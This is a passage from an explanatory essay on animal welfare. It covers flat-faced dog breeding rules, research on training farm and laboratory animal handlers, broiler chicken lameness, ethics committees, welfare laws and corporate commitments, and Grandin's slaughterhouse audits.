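Both sides could claim something from the ruling. In *English Bulldogs can still be bred*, the Norwegian Kennel Club welcomed it as recognition of its health work and said that the required tests were identical to those it already used. That is reassuring if the tests work, but it also means that, by the club's own account, the judgment changes nothing in practice for bulldogs from organised breeders. One Norwegian professor told Science Norway that the court was wrong to let bulldog breeding continue. The decision stands unless parliament changes the Act or the Supreme Court later departs from it. It restricts breeding, but people may still own cavaliers.

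The Netherlands has gone further by regulating the shape of the animals. Dutch law has forbidden breeding that harms the parents or their young since 2014. In 2019 the government set criteria for enforcing this law in short-muzzled dogs. The best known criterion requires a muzzle at least half as long as the skull, with limited exceptions, and hardly any pug comes close to meeting it. In 2020 the Dutch kennel club stopped issuing ordinary pedigrees for a dozen breeds when the parents failed the criteria. The government later set 1 January 2026 as the start date for a ban on keeping hairless and fold-eared cats, with an exemption for cats already alive. A ban on keeping these cats also applies to buyers who would otherwise import one from a country where breeding them is legal.

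Muzzle length is harder to dispute than the result of a breathing test, and measuring it can rule out unsuitable parents before any dog is ill. But a minimum length would exclude short-muzzled dogs that breathe well, which breeders can fairly object to, and a dog that meets it may still have other inherited diseases. The strongest answer to the breeders' objection is that they and owners had decades to select voluntarily for easier breathing, and the dogs' faces mostly got flatter.

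Taste can also change without a ban. In Britain, which has not banned these breeds, pug registrations with the Royal Kennel Club fell from 10,408 in 2016 to 834 in 2025, according to PDSA's response to the decline in flat-faced dogs (2026). French bulldog registrations fell from 54,074 in 2021 to 7,750 in 2025. The end of the pandemic puppy boom may explain some of this, and the true fall could be smaller because some breeders never register their dogs. Growing awareness probably also contributed, which suggests that some buyers responded to information, though slowly.

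The dogs from the boom years are still alive. PDSA had 335 French bulldogs registered in 2012 and more than 33,000 in 2025. It warns that buyers who tire of flat faces may move on to other breeds with extreme features.

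## Training the people who handle animals

Pet owners usually look after animals out of fondness, while farm workers and laboratory technicians do it because it is their job. Employers cannot order their workers to be fond of the animals, but they can train the workers, and researchers have tested whether this training makes the animals better off.

Much of this research follows a model that the Australian researchers Paul Hemsworth and Grahame Coleman set out in 1998. In the model, handlers' beliefs about animals shape how they treat them. Rough treatment makes animals afraid of people, and the fear causes stress, which harms their welfare and can make them grow, breed or give milk less well. For example, a worker who thinks pigs move only when forced will slap them. The frightened pigs freeze or crowd together, which makes them harder to move and seems to confirm the worker's belief. A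 dog owner can make the same mistake by shouting at a cowering dog.

### The evidence for each link

The link from handling to fear has the best evidence, because researchers have tested it directly. In a series of experiments, they visited pigs briefly each day. They slapped, hit or shocked some pigs whenever they approached or failed to move away, and patted or stroked others that approached. The roughly handled pigs later avoided people they had never met. In several experiments, they also grew more slowly and had a lasting rise in cortisol, a stress hormone.

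Experiments on whether fear lowers farm animals' output have given mixed results. *The Animal-Human Interface in Farm Animal Production* (Acharya, Hemsworth and colleagues, 2022) describes dairy cows that held back more milk when someone who had treated them roughly was present at milking. In one small experiment, young sows handled roughly from an early age were less likely to get pregnant than gently handled ones. In another, daily rough handling shortly before mating raised young sows' cortisol for at least three hours after each session but did not change the pregnancy rate or the number of embryos. A farmer could not have told from breeding records alone that anything was wrong.

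On commercial farms, the evidence linking animals' fear to poor output is mostly correlational. *The integration of human-animal relations into animal welfare monitoring schemes* (Hemsworth, Barnett and Coleman, 2009) lists nine comparisons between farms. The correlations ranged from 0.01 (practically nothing) to 0.58 (fairly strong), and only five of the nine were statistically significant. Even a strong correlation might arise because good managers hire calm workers and also buy better feed.

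The evidence linking beliefs to handling is also correlational. Among workers who thought that pigs took a lot of shouting and pushing to move, and did not need petting, slaps and hits made up a larger share of their handling. But researchers found no such link on 24 farms that raised chickens for meat. *Review of human-animal interactions and their impact on animal productivity and welfare* suggests this is because workers look after huge numbers of chickens and rarely touch them. Hemsworth and his co-authors attribute it to the questionnaire, which left out walking speed, the behaviour that seemed to frighten the birds most. Either explanation could be right. The link does seem to hold for laying hens. Workers who thought poorly of hens, or doubted that human contact affects them, moved faster and made more noise around them.

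### Retraining pig and dairy handlers

The best test of the whole model is to retrain handlers and see whether the animals change. The usual method is cognitive-behavioural training, which targets both handlers' habits and the beliefs behind them. Trainers explain how sensitive the animals are, even to moderate slaps, and show videos of handlers at work and of animals reacting to them. They also discuss excuses, such as a lack of time, and later send posters and newsletters so that handlers don't return to their old habits.

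*Improving the attitude and behaviour of stockpersons towards pigs* (Hemsworth, Coleman and Barnett, 1994) compared 13 Australian pig farms that received this training with 12 that did not, over two years. Trained workers became more positive about their pigs, a smaller share of their contact with the pigs was rough, and the pigs became less afraid. Breeding results tended to improve, but the evidence was weaker. Ten of the 35 farms selected did not finish the study, which could have made the results look better than they were if the least willing workers dropped out.

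*The effects of cognitive behavioral intervention on the attitude and behavior* (2002) reports two experiments on dairy farms. In the first, on 29 farms, trained workers hit and pushed the cows less, and the cows let people come closer. But fear did not fall on 36 per cent of the trained farms, and training had no significant effect on milk yield overall. Farms where fear fell produced more milk than the others, but they may have been better run to begin with. In the second, on 94 farms, training significantly increased milk yield.

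Acharya and colleagues summarise the dairy results as follows: workers' rough behaviour fell by 50 per cent, the distance at which cows moved away from people fell by 7 per cent, and milk rose by 5 per cent. They do not mention that the first experiment found no significant gain in milk. The cows' fear changed far less than the workers' behaviour did.

In *A multimedia-based cognitive-behavioural intervention program improves attitudes and handling behaviours of stockpeople*, Ruis, Coleman and colleagues randomly assigned handlers of cattle, pigs and hens in Austria and the Netherlands to training or no training. Six to eight weeks after the first visit, the trained handlers had better attitudes and behaved in a friendlier way, but the animals did not avoid people significantly less (p = 0.07). The researchers suggest that the animals needed more time to change. Among the pig handlers, training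 improved attitudes to handling but not general attitudes to pigs, according to *A multimedia-based cognitive-behavioural intervention programme improves the attitude of stockpeople*. People may therefore be able to learn to treat pigs better without liking them more.

The most detailed observations of handling are of ten Swedish lorry drivers who load pigs for slaughter. In *Training of transport drivers improves their handling of pigs during loading*, Wilhelmsson, Hemsworth and colleagues (2024) gave the drivers a two-day course, then showed each of them video clips of their own work. The researchers filmed 28 loadings and divided the recordings into five-second intervals. Drivers did something moderately or strongly rough in 30 per cent of the intervals before training and 12 per cent afterwards. Shouting and other loud noises fell from 15 per cent to 2 per cent.

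This trial had no control group, and only two drivers loaded pigs at the same farm before and after training. The drivers' measured attitudes barely changed, though only eight of them answered the second questionnaire. The course taught drivers what to do as well as what to believe, so better handling is not evidence that new beliefs caused it.

The drivers also knew about the camera, much as slaughter-plant workers know when an auditor is scoring them, so the trial shows only that they could load pigs gently while being watched. Measuring the animals' fear partly avoids this problem, because a cow's reaction to people also depends on how they have treated her when they weren't being observed. Fear fell in the earlier pig and dairy trials, which suggests that workers were gentler at those times too.

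It is less clear how long the improvement lasts. Wilhelmsson and colleagues filmed most drivers within three months of training. When they telephoned a year and a half later, five of the nine drivers they reached had left the job. The other four said they were calmer or thought more about how they handled pigs.

Hemsworth or Coleman took part in all of these trials, and their research centre helped develop ProHand, the commercial training programme that the Swedish course adapted. That is no reason to dismiss the results, but trials by researchers with no stake in the programme would be valuable. *Training the dairy workforce* (Heuwieser and Zapata Salazar, 2026) finds that training reliably increases dairy workers' knowledge and confidence, but that few studies have shown changes in their behaviour or in the herd.

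### Picking up a mouse

Laboratory staff traditionally pick up a mouse by the base of its tail. In 2010 Hurst and West compared this with guiding the mouse into a tube and lifting the tube, and with scooping it up in cupped hands. They were the first to show that lifting by the tail makes mice more anxious and more averse to people, according to *The impact of handling technique and handling frequency on laboratory mouse welfare*. Later studies confirmed this, often using a raised maze with walled and open arms. Anxious mice avoid the open arms, and mice lifted by the tail avoided them more.

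The tunnel probably works well because a mouse that senses danger looks for shelter. On an open hand it has none, and inexperienced mice quickly jump off. According to *Optimising reliability of mouse performance in behavioural testing*, mice will voluntarily approach a tunnel even after being lifted in it just once. The benefits also last through unpleasant laboratory procedures, as the title of *Benefits of tunnel handling persist after repeated restraint, injection and anaesthesia* states.

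*Effects of repetitive gentle handling of male C57BL/6NCrl mice* questions whether tunnel handling makes mice less anxious. It points out that the recommended tunnels are transparent, so mice may simply get used to heights, which would make them bolder in a raised maze. It also cites a study in which tunnel handling did not change anxiety-like behaviour. The objection to the maze results is reasonable, but getting used to heights would not explain why mice walk up to the tunnel.

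Tunnel handling takes little extra time. *Improving the practicality of using non-aversive handling methods to reduce background stress* found that lifting mice briefly in a tunnel during cage cleaning was enough to get them used to it. Mice take longer to get used to being lifted in cupped hands. After four or five sessions they were less anxious, but they were hardly more willing to approach the handler than mice lifted by the tail, and they needed extra sessions between cage cleanings to improve.

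Even so, laboratories have been slow to switch from tail handling to tunnel handling. Tail handling was still the main method about ten years after Hurst and West's study. Henderson, Smulders and Roughan (2020) surveyed laboratory staff internationally for *Identifying obstacles preventing the uptake of tunnel handling methods for laboratory mice*, because nobody knew how many had switched. Researchers had a scientific reason to change as well as a humane one, since anxious mice explore less and can distort the results of behavioural tests. Evidently, a cheap method that helps both the animal and the carer can take more than a decade to spread.

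### What wears good handling down

Trained handlers may not have time to use what they have learned. In Sweden, about 100 drivers take 2.6 million pigs to slaughter each year, roughly 26,000 per driver, often on tight schedules. Acharya and colleagues explain that farm workers with more animals spend less time on friendly contact but still have to carry out vaccinations and other unpleasant procedures. The animals then meet people mainly when something bad is about to happen. *Risk Factors for Chronic Stress in Sows Housed in Groups* points out that automation can make this worse by giving the animals fewer chances to get used to people.

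*Welfare of calves*, a scientific opinion from 2023, lists high numbers of animals per worker and time pressure as hazards. This is plausible, but it is based on expert judgement rather than a measured effect. In a study of 50 veal units supplying one company, workers on smaller farms were friendlier to their calves, for example by letting them suck their fingers, but fewer calves died on the larger farms. The study shows that friendlier handling doesn't always come with better survival. It doesn't show that heavy workloads are harmless, because farm size is only a rough proxy for animals per worker and larger farms may have had better veterinary care.

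Staff shortages and turnover also undermine training. Heuwieser and Zapata Salazar write that long shifts and frequent departures limit the training of dairy workers, and half the drivers in the Swedish trial left for other jobs. A farm that trains its workers only once may have few trained workers left two years later.

Laboratory staff often have to kill animals they have looked after. Researchers study the resulting strain as compassion fatigue, a combination of burnout and the stress of witnessing others' suffering. In *Human-animal bonds* (2026), a survey of 106 laboratory animal workers in Argentina, aspects of compassion fatigue were associated with how often workers killed animals and with having less control over the killing. The workers were surveyed only once, so the study cannot show which came first. Even without better evidence, laboratories could give staff more say over when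 and how they kill an animal, or let them pass the task to a colleague. *Professional quality of life in animal research personnel is linked to retention* (Young, Ferrara and colleagues, 2024) connects this kind of strain with whether staff stay in their jobs, so it may also add to turnover.

People also worry that handlers become hardened to suffering, but the evidence for this is indirect. If workers got used to killing, those who killed most should feel the least strain, but the Argentine survey found no sign of that. However, the workers who suffered most may already have left, and a burnt-out worker may be distressed and still treat animals carelessly. Handlers might also stop noticing suffering while still caring about it, like the owners who thought their flat-faced dogs' laboured breathing was normal. Training them to be gentle would not fix that, but a checklist or a colleague from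 another barn might help them notice.

### When kind handling pays

If fear reduces output, kind handling should pay for itself, and sometimes it probably does. Suppose a farm has 200 cows that each give 600 litres of milk a month. A 5 per cent increase would add 6,000 litres a month, and even a fifth of that would probably cover the cost of a short training course within a year. The financial case for training is strongest when people handle the animals often, the handling has been rough, and the training makes the animals less afraid.

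But farmers gain mostly from removing fear, not from adding kindness. Acharya and colleagues describe two experiments in which friendly contact with pregnant sows did not improve piglet survival or growth. The sows may well have enjoyed the attention, but the farmer gained nothing from it. The experiment in which frightened sows bred normally shows that fear does not always reduce output either. Profit therefore gives farmers a reason to stop slapping sows, at least where slapping leads to piglet losses, but little reason to start stroking them.

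Handling still tends to improve sooner than housing because it is much cheaper to change. A farmer can send a worker on a two-day course next month, while a new barn may take years to pay for. Workers also benefit, since calm pigs are easier to move. Better housing can depend on better handling. A farrowing crate holds a sow nearly still around the time she gives birth, and workers have to deal with her more in a freer pen. In *Stockperson attitudes towards Maternity Rings and farrowing crates* (2025), workers who rated the freer pen well were confident that they understood sows' behaviour, while those who favoured crates considered them indispensable. Training may therefore make workers more willing to give up crates.

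Training handlers can also become a substitute for giving up restrictive housing. Hemsworth, Barnett and Coleman suggest that some people overestimate the effect of housing on welfare, and they have good evidence that handling deserves more attention than it gets. In one experiment, brief daily friendly contact reduced the stress response even of sows kept on tethers, though the sows still could not turn round.

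## Caring for animals whose use pays the carer

Gentle handling sometimes pays for itself, but many other welfare improvements cost the farmer money, and some ways of raising output harm the animals. In *Animal welfare*, the agricultural economist McInerney (2002) described the relationship between welfare and output with a simple curve.

The curve plots an animal's welfare against its output. A wild animal starts at the left, producing little that people can use. When a farmer feeds it, shelters it and keeps predators away, output and welfare both rise. Past a certain point, output keeps rising but welfare falls, because the farmer gets the extra milk or meat by confining the animal or breeding it to produce more. At the far right, the strain is so great that the animals cannot survive and the farm fails.

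Farmers raise output past the point where animal welfare peaks because they gain from the extra output while the animals suffer the harm. McInerney (2016), in *In what sense does animal welfare have an economic value?*, calls welfare a "free good", which people overuse because it costs them nothing. This can happen even if no farmer is unkind. If one farmer gets chickens to slaughter weight a day sooner and sells them for less, neighbouring farmers have to do the same or lose money.

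McInerney meant the curve as a way of thinking. He thought most people would place housed meat chickens near the point of collapse on it. He also argued that the last gains in output harmed the animals the most, so the first cuts in output should help them a good deal at little expense. That is plausible, but it depends on the shape of the curve, which he did not derive from data.

*Animal welfare and efficient farming* is more optimistic, listing fewer deaths, less medication and higher prices among the ways good welfare can raise profits. Both views can be right, depending on how well a farm is run. A farmer who slaps sows and leaves disease untreated can improve both welfare and output by changing those practices. An EU-funded project summarised by CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, concluded that such gains were still possible, but farms already using the best methods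 faced an unavoidable trade-off between better housing and lower costs.

### Why crowding can pay

The curve shows output per animal, but a farmer's income depends on what the whole shed earns. Suppose a farmer can keep either 15 or 19 chickens per square metre in a shed of 1,000 square metres. At the higher density, more birds die or grow poorly, so the average profit per bird falls from 50p to 42p.

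15 birds per square metre: 15,000 × £0.50 = £7,500

19 birds per square metre: 19,000 × £0.42 = £7,980

Each bird does worse, but the farmer earns £480 more per batch. Crowding would remain more profitable unless profit per bird fell below about 39p (£7,500 ÷ 19,000). So although a healthy bird is more profitable than a sickly one, this farmer still has no financial reason to keep healthier birds.

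The profits are invented, but the densities are realistic. If the birds weigh 2.2 kilograms each, the two options come to 33 and 42 kilograms of chicken per square metre. Conventional European farms stock up to 42, according to Faunalytics' *The Impact Of The European Chicken Commitment*.

### Chickens that outgrow their legs

Meat chickens probably suffer more from how people have bred them than from crowding. Researchers at the University of Alberta compared a strain not selectively bred since 1957, another from 1978, and a commercial bird from 2005. At 56 days the birds weighed on average 905, 1,808 and 4,202 grams. All three ate the same modern feed, so breeding must explain most of the difference. Over the first six weeks, the 2005 birds needed about 1.7 kilograms of feed per kilogram gained, while the 1957 birds needed 2.9, partly because they wasted more.

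In *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (2008), Knowles, Kestin and colleagues measured how well chickens raised for meat could walk. Trained vets visited 176 British flocks about three days before slaughter and scored roughly 51,000 birds from 0 (normal) to 5 (unable to stand). At an average age of 40 days, 27.6 per cent scored 3 or worse, and 3.3 per cent could hardly walk. The national figures were probably higher, because the survey covered only companies that volunteered.

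Many of the conditions associated with better walking also slowed growth. Birds walked better if they had more hours of darkness, when they eat little or nothing. They also walked better if their feed pellets were broken, probably because they ate less. Crowding had a smaller effect. By the team's estimates, going from 15 to 19 birds per square metre in the hypothetical shed would worsen the average score by about 0.1 points, while replacing one of the two main commercial breeds with the other would change it by 0.24. These are correlations, but they suggest that more space alone would not cure the lameness. At one company, 8.5 per cent of birds scored 3 or worse on first visits, against 23 to 30 per cent at the other four. Farmers could therefore reduce lameness somewhat without giving up fast-growing birds.

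A bird could walk badly without being in pain, so researchers have used painkillers to test whether lame birds are in pain. Danbury (2000), in *Self-selection of the analgesic drug carprofen by lame broiler chickens*, gave birds a choice between ordinary feed and feed containing the painkiller carprofen. Lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than sound birds did, and the lamer they were, the higher the proportion of it they chose. But Hothersall, Caplen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Effects of carprofen, meloxicam and butorphanol on broiler chickens' performance* that a later team failed to replicate this.

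Other tests measure how well the birds move or stand, rather than what they choose to eat. In *Effect of carprofen on lameness in broiler chickens*, sound birds crossed an obstacle course in about 11 seconds. Lame birds took 34 seconds, or 18 after a dose of carprofen. Hothersall and colleagues found that carprofen and a similar drug did not make lame birds cross an obstacle more often, but helped them stand for longer in shallow water before sitting down. Both drugs reduce inflammation, so they might loosen a stiff joint that did not hurt. The researchers tried an opioid to rule this out, but it seemed to make the birds sleepy. Lameness probably hurts many of these birds, though the experiments cannot show how much. According to McKenna's *Unbuilding the Chicken of Tomorrow*, Webster estimated in the 1990s that about a quarter of birds from heavy strains were in chronic pain for a third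 of their lives.

Slower-growing breeds are the obvious remedy. *Providing organic macro minerals and an elevated platform improved tibia characteristics* found that they walked better and had fewer sores on their feet and hocks. *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death*, a Danish study, found no significant difference in leg disorders between types of production. But it examined birds that had died or been killed by farmers, so it provides little evidence about how the survivors walked.

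The main drawback of slower-growing birds is the cost of feed. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* calculates that a bird would need 27 per cent more feed energy if it took 56 days to reach slaughter weight, about three weeks longer than today's birds. The breeds that companies have promised to buy grow faster than that. In a Dutch example from Faunalytics, they take 47 to 49 days, compared with 42 for a conventional bird.

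### The three Rs and the committees

Laboratories face a sharper conflict, because an experiment may require a mouse to have a tumour.

In 1959 William Russell and Rex Burch published *The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique*, which set out what laboratories now call the three Rs. Replacement means using something that cannot feel, such as cultured cells, instead of a living animal. Reduction means getting the same information from fewer animals. Refinement means making the remaining procedures less distressing, for example by lifting mice in a tunnel.

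The three Rs can conflict. If a researcher operates on one monkey twice, a second monkey escapes surgery, but the first has to go through it again. Researchers can also cut numbers too far, because an experiment with too few mice to detect an effect wastes all of them.

In Britain and the European Union, reviewers of animal experiments must also weigh a project's likely harm against its likely benefit. Suppose a team wants to test a stroke drug on 60 rats. The reviewers ask whether cells could answer the question, whether 40 rats would be enough, how much pain the surgery will cause, and when the team must kill a suffering rat early. They then ask how much good the drug could do and how likely the study is to achieve it. In 1986 the biologist Patrick Bateson proposed rating suffering, the quality of the research and the likelihood of benefit separately. Reviewers would then refuse work that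 causes great suffering unless it rated well on the other two.

Committees that review animal experiments have no common unit for comparing a rat's pain with a patient's recovery. The harm is nearly certain, but the benefit is doubtful because most drugs that work in animals fail in people. The applicant's colleagues often sit on the committee. In the United States, the Animal Welfare Act requires committees to check that researchers have considered alternatives and pain relief, but it does not explicitly require committees to weigh harm against benefit.

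In a study published in *Science* in 2001, the psychologists Scott Plous and Harold Herzog tested whether American committees judge alike. They took 150 protocols that 50 committees had recently reviewed, removed the identifying details and gave each protocol to a second committee. The two committees agreed no more often than chance would predict, even on painful or fatal procedures.

Two committees that each approved 80 per cent of protocols at random would agree by chance 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The finding means that knowing the first verdict would not have helped anyone guess the second. A normal review lets members question the researcher, which an anonymous file does not, so the result may not hold for ordinary reviews. If it does, whether an experiment goes ahead depends a good deal on which university proposes it. Closer agreement would not prove that the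 committees were right, because scientists who all use animals may share the same bias.

### Plans to replace animal tests

The US government has recently put more weight on replacement. In April 2025 the Food and Drug Administration published a road map for reducing animal tests of drug safety, according to *What New Animal Welfare Enforcement Push Means For Cos* (Patel, 2026). That autumn the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., reportedly told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to end its own research on primates. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency announced a goal of phasing out animal testing.

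The British government published a strategy in November 2025 that aims to end animal tests for skin and eye irritation by the end of 2026 and to use fewer dogs and primates in some drug studies by 2030. Makers of animal medicines support the European Union's plan to phase out animal testing, according to The Poultry Site's *Animal health sector backs EU plan to phase out animal testing* (2026). They want the EU to promote methods that replace animal tests worldwide, presumably because a company that sells everywhere must still test on animals if one large country requires it.

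These are mostly plans rather than results. American officials cited costs and scientific limitations as well as ethics, which matters because replacing animals is easier when the people who use them also have something to gain from stopping. Replacement will probably go fastest in routine safety tests, where researchers answer the same narrow question each time, and more slowly in basic research on whole bodies.

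### Animals that the law does not count

The US Animal Welfare Act protects animals according to what people use them for. Since 2002 its definition of "animal" has left out rats, mice and birds bred for research. It also leaves out farm animals used for food, and all cold-blooded animals.

| Animal | Inside the Act | Outside the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Pig | In a study of heart disease | On a farm, or in a study of how to make pigs grow faster |
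| Rat | Bred for the wholesale pet trade | Bred for research |
| Chicken | On show in a zoo | Raised for meat or eggs |

The US Animal Welfare Act covers pigs used in biomedical research but not those used in research on farm production, although a pig feels no less in one than in the other. The Act also excludes mice bred for research, even though researchers can score a mouse's pain from its face. These exclusions cover the uses that involve the most animals, where rules would cost the most.

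Other rules fill some of the gaps. A federal policy protects laboratory mice at institutions that take public health funding. State cruelty laws can apply to farm animals, but many states exempt customary farming practices. Federal officials do not apply the humane slaughter law to poultry.

In February 2026 the Trump administration announced a push to enforce the Act, especially for dogs. Scott-Reid (2026) points out in *Trump's 'New Era of Animal Welfare' Excludes Almost All Farm Animals* that the agenda leaves out nearly all of the 10 billion land animals Americans farm for food each year. It helps dogs that voters are fond of them and that few businesses depend on treating them badly.

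### Bans

A law that capped the invented shed at 15 birds per square metre would cost the farmer £480 a batch. But it would bind competitors too, so the price of chicken could rise to cover some of the loss. Shoppers would barely notice the increase. McInerney estimates that the farm's share of the retail price of food is about a quarter on average, so a 10 per cent rise in farming costs adds about 2.5 per cent in the shop. The share is higher for eggs and milk, which need less processing. Such a law works only if it also covers imports, since otherwise shops can buy from crowded sheds abroad.

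Bans also protect animals whose buyers don't care about them. For this reason, McInerney treats the legal minimum as a public good that everyone has to pay for, whatever their own preferences. Above that minimum, he would leave people free to choose.

But bans take a long time. In 1999 the European Union voted to ban bare battery cages for hens from 2012, and 13 member states still missed the deadline. The ban still allowed larger cages with a nest and a perch. In 2021, after nearly 1.4 million people signed a petition, the European Commission promised to propose a ban on the remaining cages by the end of 2023, but it never did. On 25 November 2026 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had failed in its duty by not giving a new timetable, according to Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after "historic victory"* (2026). The Commission now plans new rules for hens and meat chickens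 by the end of 2026 and for pigs by July 2027. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) reports that a leaked draft would give egg producers until 2040 to give up cages.

### Buyers' commitments

Supermarkets and restaurant chains can act sooner than parliaments by refusing to buy from the worst farms. Since 2017 campaigners have asked them to sign the Better Chicken Commitment, which requires slower-growing breeds, more space, natural light and other improvements by 2026. More than 410 companies in Europe have signed. Poultry World's *European ChickenTrack 2025* covers 107 of the most influential, of which only 76 reported their progress. Of those, 36 had moved less than 10 per cent of their chicken to slower-growing breeds, and 17 had moved none. KFC in the UK and Ireland had reached 0.7 per cent. Eighteen British brands, including KFC, Burger King and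 Nando's, have since withdrawn, many citing the breed requirement.

Some companies kept their promises. The British supermarket Waitrose went from 14 to 100 per cent slower-growing birds in a year, and the Norwegian retailer REMA 1000 also met the whole commitment early. Companies can therefore sell slower-growing chicken on a commercial scale, at least if their customers will pay for it.

Companies have been much more willing to give chickens space and light than to switch to slower-growing breeds. According to the campaign group The Humane League UK, about 80 per cent of British production now has a maximum of 30 kilograms of chicken per square metre, whereas in 2017 the maximum was 38 kilograms for about 95 per cent of production. About 95 per cent of birds now have natural light and enrichment. Slower-growing breeds rose only from 4 or 5 per cent of birds to about 10 per cent, while the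 number of chickens killed each year rose from around 1 billion to over 1.2 billion. By these figures, Britain now raises roughly 1.08 billion fast-growing chickens a year, up from 950 million before the campaign.

Egg campaigns worked better. The cage-free share of British egg production rose from 52 per cent in 2017 to about 83 per cent, according to THL UK. Shoppers know what a cage is, and egg boxes have to state how farmers kept the hens, but chicken labels rarely mention breed. In THL UK's survey of 754 people in January 2026, a large majority said that chicken welfare mattered to them, but far fewer knew about fast-growing breeds. This is a problem for McInerney's argument that people value welfare as they perceive it, because a shopper can be satisfied by the mistaken belief that a lame chicken lived well.

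### Paying for better care

The farmer with the invented shed would choose 15 birds per square metre for a bonus of a little over 3p per bird (£480 ÷ 15,000). A supermarket or a government could pay this. IEEP's *Phasing out cages in the laying hen sector* examines how EU farm subsidies for 2028 to 2034 could help egg producers give up cages. Paying farmers avoids punishing those who built cages when the law allowed them, which makes it easier to get their support.

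Improvements that carers are paid to make may last only as long as the payments do, and the payer has to decide what to reward. Stocking density is easy to check, but a bonus for keeping it low would do little for birds' legs. Rewarding sound legs requires someone to watch the birds walk. According to Footprint's *Willing to pay for higher welfare*, the British government has commissioned a tool that uses the judgements of 13 experts to score welfare from 0 to 100 on 12 criteria. The tool could show which improvements give the best value, although another panel might score them differently.

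Replacing animals removes the carer's conflict of interest, and a laboratory that no longer keeps rabbits doesn't need welfare inspections. So far, replacement has progressed further in safety testing than in food production.

### Reform or abolition

Webster has long argued that people can farm animals humanely if they give them a decent life and a gentle death. Gary Francione, an American legal scholar, argued in *Animals, Property, and the Law* (1995) that this cannot work while people own animals. The law typically forbids "unnecessary" suffering, but courts accept the use and ask only whether the suffering was necessary for it. As a result, Francione argues, an owner's minor interest outweighs an animal's vital one, and welfare laws require little more than the care that makes animals profitable. He wants people to stop using animals and thinks welfare reforms mainly make buyers feel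 better about continuing to use them.

The treatment of meat chickens partly supports Francione's argument that ownership limits care to what is profitable. Companies agreed to more light and space but mostly balked at changing the breed, which matters more for the birds' legs and costs more in feed. The exclusions in the Animal Welfare Act also fit his argument. Europe's ban on bare battery cages does not, because those cages produced cheap eggs and governments outlawed them at the farmers' expense. Many pet owners also spend far more on an animal than it could ever earn them. Francione can reply that this depends on the owner's goodwill, since the same owner may legally have a healthy dog put down. Owners evidently can care for animals beyond what is profitable, but ownership leaves an animal with little protection when its owner stops caring.

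The two sides also disagree about whether reform delays abolition. British chicken consumption rose while conditions in the sheds improved, as Francione might have predicted. But THL UK attributes the rise to chicken's reputation as a cheap, healthy meat, and nobody knows how much chicken people would have eaten without the improvements.

Welfare science cannot settle the dispute over killing animals. If a slower-growing chicken walks comfortably until a painless death at seven weeks, Webster would consider that an improvement. Francione holds that any animal that can feel has an interest in staying alive, so the killing wrongs the chicken even if it walked comfortably. People who agree with him about killing can still want the chickens now in sheds to have sounder legs. He replies that campaigners have limited time and should spend it persuading people to stop eating chickens.

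## Inspecting and auditing the care

Bans, contracts and labels help animals only if someone checks that carers comply. One check that seems to have worked well was mostly a count of how many cattle fell, mooed or needed a second shot on their way to slaughter.

### Five counts at the slaughterhouse

In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture hired the animal scientist Temple Grandin to survey how slaughterhouses handled and stunned animals. Workers usually stun cattle with a captive bolt gun, which drives a steel bolt into the skull, and then hang them up to bleed. In *Welfare of cattle during slaughter and the prevention of nonambulatory (downer) cattle*, Grandin (2001) reports that only three of the ten beef plants she visited stunned at least 95 per cent of cattle with the first shot. One plant hung up a fully conscious animal. Workers at one plant paralysed bulls with an electric prod,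 although they knew she was there for the government. Grandin thinks such practices had come to seem normal because the plants had nothing to compare themselves with.

Temple Grandin devised a score based on five yes-or-no questions about each of 100 animals. *Progress and Challenges in Animal Handling and Slaughter in the U.S.* (Grandin, 2006) gives the pass marks below, which are the meat industry's own voluntary standards.

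| What the auditor counts | Pass mark for cattle |
|---|---|
| Stunned at the first attempt | At least 95% |
| Unconscious before workers hang it up | 100% |
| Moos or bellows on the way to the stunner or in the stunning box | No more than 3% |
| Falls | No more than 1% |
| Moved with an electric prod | No more than 25% |

A plant also fails automatically if a worker beats an animal, drags one that can't walk, or deliberately slams a gate on one.

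Grandin borrowed the method from food safety, where inspectors watch a few points where many different mistakes show up. When she observed 1,125 cattle in six plants, 112 of them mooed or bellowed, and in all but two cases she could see why. The animal had been prodded, had slipped, had been hit by a stunning shot that missed its mark, or was being squeezed too hard by a machine. An auditor can detect these problems by counting moos, without inspecting each machine.

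McDonald's began auditing its suppliers this way in 1999.

| | 1996 | 1999 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beef plants that passed on stunning | 30% of 10 | 90% of 41 | 98% of 50 |
| Cattle stunned with the first shot (average) | 89.5% | 96.2% | 98.6% |
| Cattle that mooed or bellowed (average) | 8% | 2.4% | 2.0% |

The threat of losing a customer probably accounted for much of the audits' effect. McDonald's bought from about 90 per cent of large and medium-sized American beef plants. According to Grandin, managers did not take the audits seriously until McDonald's dropped a very large plant from its list of suppliers. Three plants that kept having trouble passed after they got a new manager or superintendent.

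Managers could also use the counts to find what needed fixing, and most repairs were cheap. A non-slip floor for the stunning box usually cost between $200 and $3,000. Cattle dislike walking into the dark, and at one plant a lamp over a dark entrance cut the share that mooed from 8 per cent to zero. Of 74 beef and pork plants, only two had to buy major equipment.

The before and after figures come from different plants, and there was no comparison group of similar plants that McDonald's did not audit. Grandin (1999), in *Improvements in Handling and Stunning of Beef Cattle in Slaughter for 1999*, notes that the mix of plants changed even within that year. The same report gives the 1996 average for mooing as 12 per cent, not 8, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Grandin also devised the score, trained the auditors and audited 27 of the 41 plants herself.

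The audits probably caused much of the improvement, though workers might also have behaved better because an auditor was watching. In 1996 they knew that Grandin was watching and still did badly. By 2003 most plants at least had well-maintained stunning guns and non-slip floors, which would still help after the auditor left.

To get a good score for prod use, some workers beat stubborn animals instead of prodding them. The pass mark allows prods on a quarter of animals partly to prevent this. Grandin found that handling became rough again without regular measurement, even where bruised meat was costing the plant money. The best plants scored both shifts every week. Some of the worst abuse took place in plants that no big restaurant or supermarket bought from, and the audits did nothing for animals there.

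### Dogs without water

The USDA also inspects commercial dog breeders, through its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). In February 2025 the department's Office of Inspector General published a much less encouraging account of that work, *Animal Care Program Oversight of Dog Breeder Inspections*. The office's auditors had accompanied inspectors to see what they did.

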